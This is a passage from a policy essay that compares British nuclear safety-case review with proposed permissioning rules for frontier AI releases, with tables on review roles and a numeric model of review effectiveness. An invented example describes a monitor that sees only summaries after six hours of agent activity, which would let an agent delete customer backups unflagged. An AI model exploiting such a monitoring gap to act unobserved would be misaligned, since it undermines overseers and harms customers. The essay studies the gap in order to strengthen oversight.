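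California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a grave danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. It does not list outside evaluators. An employee who told METR about a concealed test might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general, even though METR would be better able to understand the problem. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believed they had lost their jobs over this kind of contact.

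Federal protection is less certain. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came included protections for AI employees. The draft's sponsors then split it into 11 bills, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no section on such protections. The bill would let any member of the public report a serious incident in confidence, so an employee could too, but it would require the government to review only developers' reports.

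## How would these conditions fit together in one arrangement?

Britain's nuclear sites combine most of these conditions. The operating company writes the safety case, pays most of the people who check it and decides what to do, but an outside regulator hears about serious objections and can stop the work. An AI developer could copy much of this for a release, but it would still need an objective set by someone else, a reviewer it didn't choose, and a rule against launching until serious objections are answered.

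### One submission at a nuclear site

Suppose a company wants to replace the software that controls the emergency cooling pumps at its nuclear power station. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to the company's licence, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out. One of them requires the company to justify in writing any modification that may affect safety. The submission then passes through these hands:

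| Step | Who does it | Who pays them | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the case | Company staff or contractors | The company | Nothing |
| Peer review | Qualified staff, often with other jobs | The company | Nothing, but the company should record how it dealt with their findings |
| Independent assessment | People outside the teams that wrote the case and run the plant | The company | They can object, and the company's internal safety regulator may have to agree before start-up |
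| Nuclear safety committee | At least seven people, one or more of them independent of the company's operation | The company, through salaries and fees | Nothing, but it can advise the company to reject the case |
| Decision | Senior managers, overseen by the board | The company | The whole change |
| Regulation | ONR inspectors | Mostly the industry, through compulsory charges | Consent, where ONR has required it |

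Before the reviews begin, the company grades the submission by the harm that could result if its engineers designed or carried out the change badly. ONR's *LC 14*, a guide for inspectors, says the grade should depend on this potential harm, not on the estimated risk. Otherwise, an author who wrongly thought a failure was very unlikely would get a lighter review. The pump software would get a high grade, so it would need every step in the table.

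The peer reviewer checks that the author has identified the hazards and used accepted methods. The independent assessors then examine the case in more depth. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) tells inspectors to look for an internal challenge team with a direct line to the company's most senior safety director, and through that person to the board. The team should be able to advise managers to halt work. If managers decide not to act on a letter of concern from the team, they should reply formally and record why.

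The safety committee needs five members at its meeting, including an independent one. ONR's 2026 guide to these committees says they should only advise, because having to approve proposals could undermine that role. The committee therefore can't stop the new software, but the company must send ONR a full record within 14 days of each meeting. If the company intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must tell ONR why as soon as practicable, and ONR can stop the software.

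This duty covers only advice that could significantly affect safety or compliance with the licence. The company can reject lesser comments without telling ONR. This spares ONR from reading about minor objections, but ONR may not learn of a serious concern if the committee words it too politely.

The company needs ONR's consent to start a stage of a modification only where ONR has specified this. ONR can also order the company to halt a modification or shut down a plant, and the company can't restart without ONR's consent. This lets a regulator with limited staff concentrate on the most dangerous proposals and still keep the power to stop the others.

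The company pays everyone who checks the submission before it reaches ONR, so most of these reviewers would do badly on the earlier test of financial ties. The procedure compensates by ensuring that their objections can reach people outside the company. The licence also protects their resources by requiring the company to maintain enough money and staff for safe operation and to justify reorganisations that may affect safety. ONR can halt a reorganisation. An AI developer under the same rule would have to justify moving its safety engineers to another project.

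These rules and expectations don't show how well the committees work. ONR warns inspectors that checking a company's arrangements for its committee will not necessarily show whether the committee is effective.

### The price of the nuclear procedure

In its guide to safety cases, ONR warns inspectors about the faults on Haddon-Cave's list, including reports padded to give them a "thud factor", and about seven more traps described by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is the "apologetic safety case", which explains away a known defect on the grounds that redesigning the system would cost too much.

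The industry also complains about delay. In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, named risk aversion first among three regulatory causes of high cost and delay, and traced that aversion to a system that punishes failure. According to World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*, the taskforce found a "systemic failure" involving regulators, government and industry, and made 47 recommendations. Its interim report (2025) had also warned of a "cliff-edge drop" in ONR's capability as staff retire.

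The UK government has accepted all the recommendations in principle. It plans to give each nuclear project one lead regulator and to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. The taskforce looked at nuclear regulation as a whole, so its findings don't show how much of the delay comes from reviewing safety cases. In its guidance on safety documentation, ONR tells companies to allow "sufficient time" for its assessment but doesn't say how long that is. An AI developer would want a deadline for the regulator as well as for itself.

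### The same procedure for an AI release

For example, before a developer trained an agent to work on customers' computers for days without supervision, an outside body would set the objective, such as a limit on the yearly chance that the agent causes more than $1 billion of losses in one incident. The developer couldn't change this limit later. Similarly, once ONR has approved an important nuclear document, a company can't alter it without another approval.

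During development, staff log each hazard with the person responsible for it and the evidence that would close it. An internal challenge team reports to the board and must agree before training, internal use and release. The team can stop the project while a serious hazard is listed but unassessed, as BAE left H73.

As training nears its end, a common fund assigns and pays an outside reviewer. The reviewer can start with the parts of the case that don't depend on the finished model, such as the monitoring software. Once the final model and all the documents are ready, the reviewer has 20 business days to examine them, the developer has five to reply, and a second round takes five more.

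The reviewer separates defeaters that could change the conclusion from lesser comments, and the developer must answer each defeater in writing. This borrows the nuclear industry's distinction between advice and other remarks, but here the person raising the objection decides which category it belongs to. The safety case must also disclose where AI helped to write or analyse it, as ONR now expects of nuclear companies.

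A named executive then decides whether to release the agent and signs the reasons. If the reviewer still considers a defeater unanswered, an outside panel rules on it within ten business days, and the launch waits for the ruling. Policy Exchange, a think tank, has published a similar proposal for nuclear power, in which a tribunal chaired by a High Court judge would settle disputes between the Office for Nuclear Regulation and builders within weeks. A judge could weigh the costs and benefits of an extra safety measure, but an AI panel would also need members who could tell whether a test result supports the claim the developer bases on it.

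After the release, the case reopens if, for example, the developer gives the agent a new tool, the monitor misses more dangerous actions than was assumed in the case, or a similar agent causes an accident at another company. The case also expires after a few months, whereas nuclear companies normally carry out a full review every ten years.

The developer may need to repair a safeguard faster than any of this allows. Nuclear companies can adopt a procedure for urgent safety proposals, in which they consult as many committee members as they can reach and take the matter to a full meeting afterwards. ONR doesn't let them use it for commercial convenience. An AI developer could likewise use such a procedure to block a newly discovered jailbreak at once, but not to add a feature.

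Some of this already exists, mainly inside OpenAI and mainly for training:

| Element | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Objective set by an outside body before training | Proposal |
| Hazards logged during development | Partial: OpenAI requires evidence throughout training, but outsiders can't see whether it keeps a full log |
| Internal challenge | OpenAI has introduced a written dissent for training runs |
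| Outside reviewer assigned and paid through a pool | Proposal; developers choose the present evaluators |
| Minimum review period | A voluntary standard suggests 20 business days |
| Written reply to each defeater | OpenAI's training teams must answer the internal dissent; a duty to answer outside reviewers is a proposal |
| Named decision-maker | OpenAI names the managers who sign off training runs |
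| Rule for disagreement | OpenAI's managers can veto a run; an outside panel is a proposal |
| Conditions that reopen the case | In OpenAI's guidelines for training; a proposal for releases |

### A monitoring gap two weeks before launch

In this invented example, a monitor reads the record of everything the agent does and flags dangerous actions. When a task lasts more than six hours, other software shortens the record to save memory, and the monitor receives only a summary. The agent could delete a customer's backups in the seventh hour without setting off an alert. Two weeks before launch, an engineer notices that long tasks hardly ever produce alerts. Repairing and retesting the monitor will take four weeks, which would delay the launch by two weeks. The developer could also launch on time and limit tasks to six hours.

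If the developer reviews its own work, the engineer reports the fault in the monitor to her manager. The company's objective concerns the model's capabilities, so the fault may not count against it. The manager can delay the launch, impose a six-hour limit that would annoy customers, or add a paragraph to the safety case explaining that long tasks are rare. Adding the paragraph is by far the easiest option, and nobody outside the company would know that the manager had considered others.

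A voluntary embedded evaluator might hear about the gap from the engineer or find it in the monitor's records, depending on whether the agreed questions cover monitoring and whether the engineer may talk freely. The evaluator can press the company to act and may be able to publish the finding. But the company could reasonably redact details that an attacker could use, and it could launch before the report came out.

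Under permissioning, the outside reviewer would have examined the monitor before the model was finished and might have found the problem weeks earlier. If only the engineer finds it, her entry in the hazard log reopens the claim about monitoring, and the launch can't go ahead until the reviewer accepts a reply. The developer would probably offer the six-hour limit, which the reviewer could check in a day or two. The weak point is the engineer's decision to make the entry, because she and her colleagues know it could stop the launch.

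We can compare these arrangements using the opening model of coverage (c), detection (d) and heeding (h), though all the values are guesses. Here d also requires somebody to report the gap to whoever decides, and h includes restricting a launch as well as delaying it.

| Arrangement | c | d | h | Launches delayed or restricted, out of 100 with such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12 |
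| Voluntary embedded evaluation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 29 |
| Permissioning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 51 |

Permissioning has a lower d than embedded evaluation because staff may say less when their words can block a release. On these figures, it still stops more flawed launches than embedded evaluation, though almost half get through. If fear of the consequences pushed its d below about 0.34, embedded evaluation would stop more.

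### The cost of false alarms

The opening model has 100 systems, ten of them with a gap like this, and 18 mistaken objections. Under permissioning, about 17 of those objections delay a launch, and the arrangement stops about five flawed launches. If each delay lasts two weeks, the developers lose 34 weeks in total, or nearly seven weeks of needless delay for each flawed launch stopped. For an AI model that earns $5 billion a year, a delay of that length postpones roughly $650 million in sales.

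Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how often such a gap leads to a disaster. If one flawed launch in 20 causes a $10 billion loss, stopping a flawed launch saves $500 million on average, which is less than the $650 million cost of the needless delays. But if half of the delayed customers buy the model later anyway, that cost falls to about $325 million, and the arrangement is worthwhile.

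A faster panel would reduce needless delay more than a slightly better reviewer would. If the panel rejected mistaken objections in three days instead of two weeks, the needless delay would fall from 34 weeks to about seven. The panel would also have to be fair, because it could meet a three-day deadline by dismissing every objection.

The regulator's own incentives could increase the number of false alarms, because people will blame an official who approves a dangerous model but rarely notice one who delays a safe model. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's complaint about a system that punishes failure would probably apply to AI too. Publishing the panel's rulings would help, since anyone could then count how often the regulator had objected without good reason.

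### Where the conditions conflict

The people who know most about a frontier model tend to work for its developer or have recently left. Nuclear committees deal with a similar problem by mixing insiders and outsiders. A retired employee may join, but not as the only independent member. Contractors and consultants to the company don't count as independent, and someone from a firm that works for the company counts only if effective internal barriers separate them from that work. An AI review team could use the same rules. Accenture's evaluators would then have to show that they were properly separated from the firm's joint business with Anthropic.

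But one independent member out of seven is a low minimum. It may be enough at a nuclear site because ONR has its own inspectors and can reject a member it considers unsuitable. Without such a regulator, an AI review team should have a majority of outsiders, even if they take longer to understand the system.

Reviewers also need access to secrets, and each person who learns a secret makes a leak more likely. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends basing the level of access on how critical the decision is. In the monitoring example, the reviewer and the regulator would need to know exactly when the record becomes a summary. The public would need to know only that the reviewer had found a gap in monitoring and that the developer had limited the agent's tasks until it was fixed. This works if the regulator gets the unredacted report, because redactions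 then can't hide the problem from the person who has to act on it.

Thorough review conflicts with speed most in the final stage. The 30 business days in this design would take up most of the seven weeks that a leading company typically stays ahead. Reviewing the monitor and the training environment earlier would shorten that stage, and grading changes by hazard would let small updates go ahead after only an internal check. DeepMind's reviewers left open whether a much quicker review was possible. If it isn't, somebody has to choose between a later release and a less reliable review, and a company racing its competitors shouldn't make that choice alone.

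Strict consequences are the hardest condition to reconcile with candour. The same reviewers want safety cases to come from a no-blame culture in which people regard criticism as healthy. That culture is much harder to support when a criticism costs the company $200 million than when it leads to another paragraph in the safety case. The arrangement should therefore treat a developer much more leniently if it reports a gap than if it hides one. A developer that logged the monitoring gap could launch with a six-hour limit, whereas one that concealed it could lose permission to sell the agent. The engineer would need legal protection in both cases.

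### Which condition to strengthen first

If only one condition can be strengthened, it should be the consequence of an adverse finding. Under the guesses for a developer working alone, 12 out of 100 flawed launches are delayed or restricted. Doubling h, the chance that an adverse finding delays or restricts a launch, to 0.8 would raise this to 24. A reviewer who found every gap would also raise it to 24, and an objective that covered every danger would raise it only to 20.

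This assumes that developers now ignore more good objections than reviewers miss. There is some support for that, since outside reviewers have found serious faults in a few months of part-time work, but no public case shows a developer stopping a release because an argument failed. However, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its own test results. If developers already act on four-fifths of the objections they hear, detection becomes the weakest factor in this example, and assigning independent reviewers should come first.

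It also assumes that developers don't respond by narrowing their objectives or discouraging staff from reporting problems. Either response would cancel the gain from doubling h if it halved c or d. Freezing the objectives before training would guard against narrowing, even if the developer had written them.

Governments could start without a full permissioning regime. They could copy the nuclear rule on rejected advice and require a developer to tell a regulator, before launch, whenever it intends to overrule a reviewer's serious objection, and why. The developer could still go ahead, so this would raise h less than a power to stop the release would. But a regulator with ten engineers could read every notice, which it could not do with every safety case.
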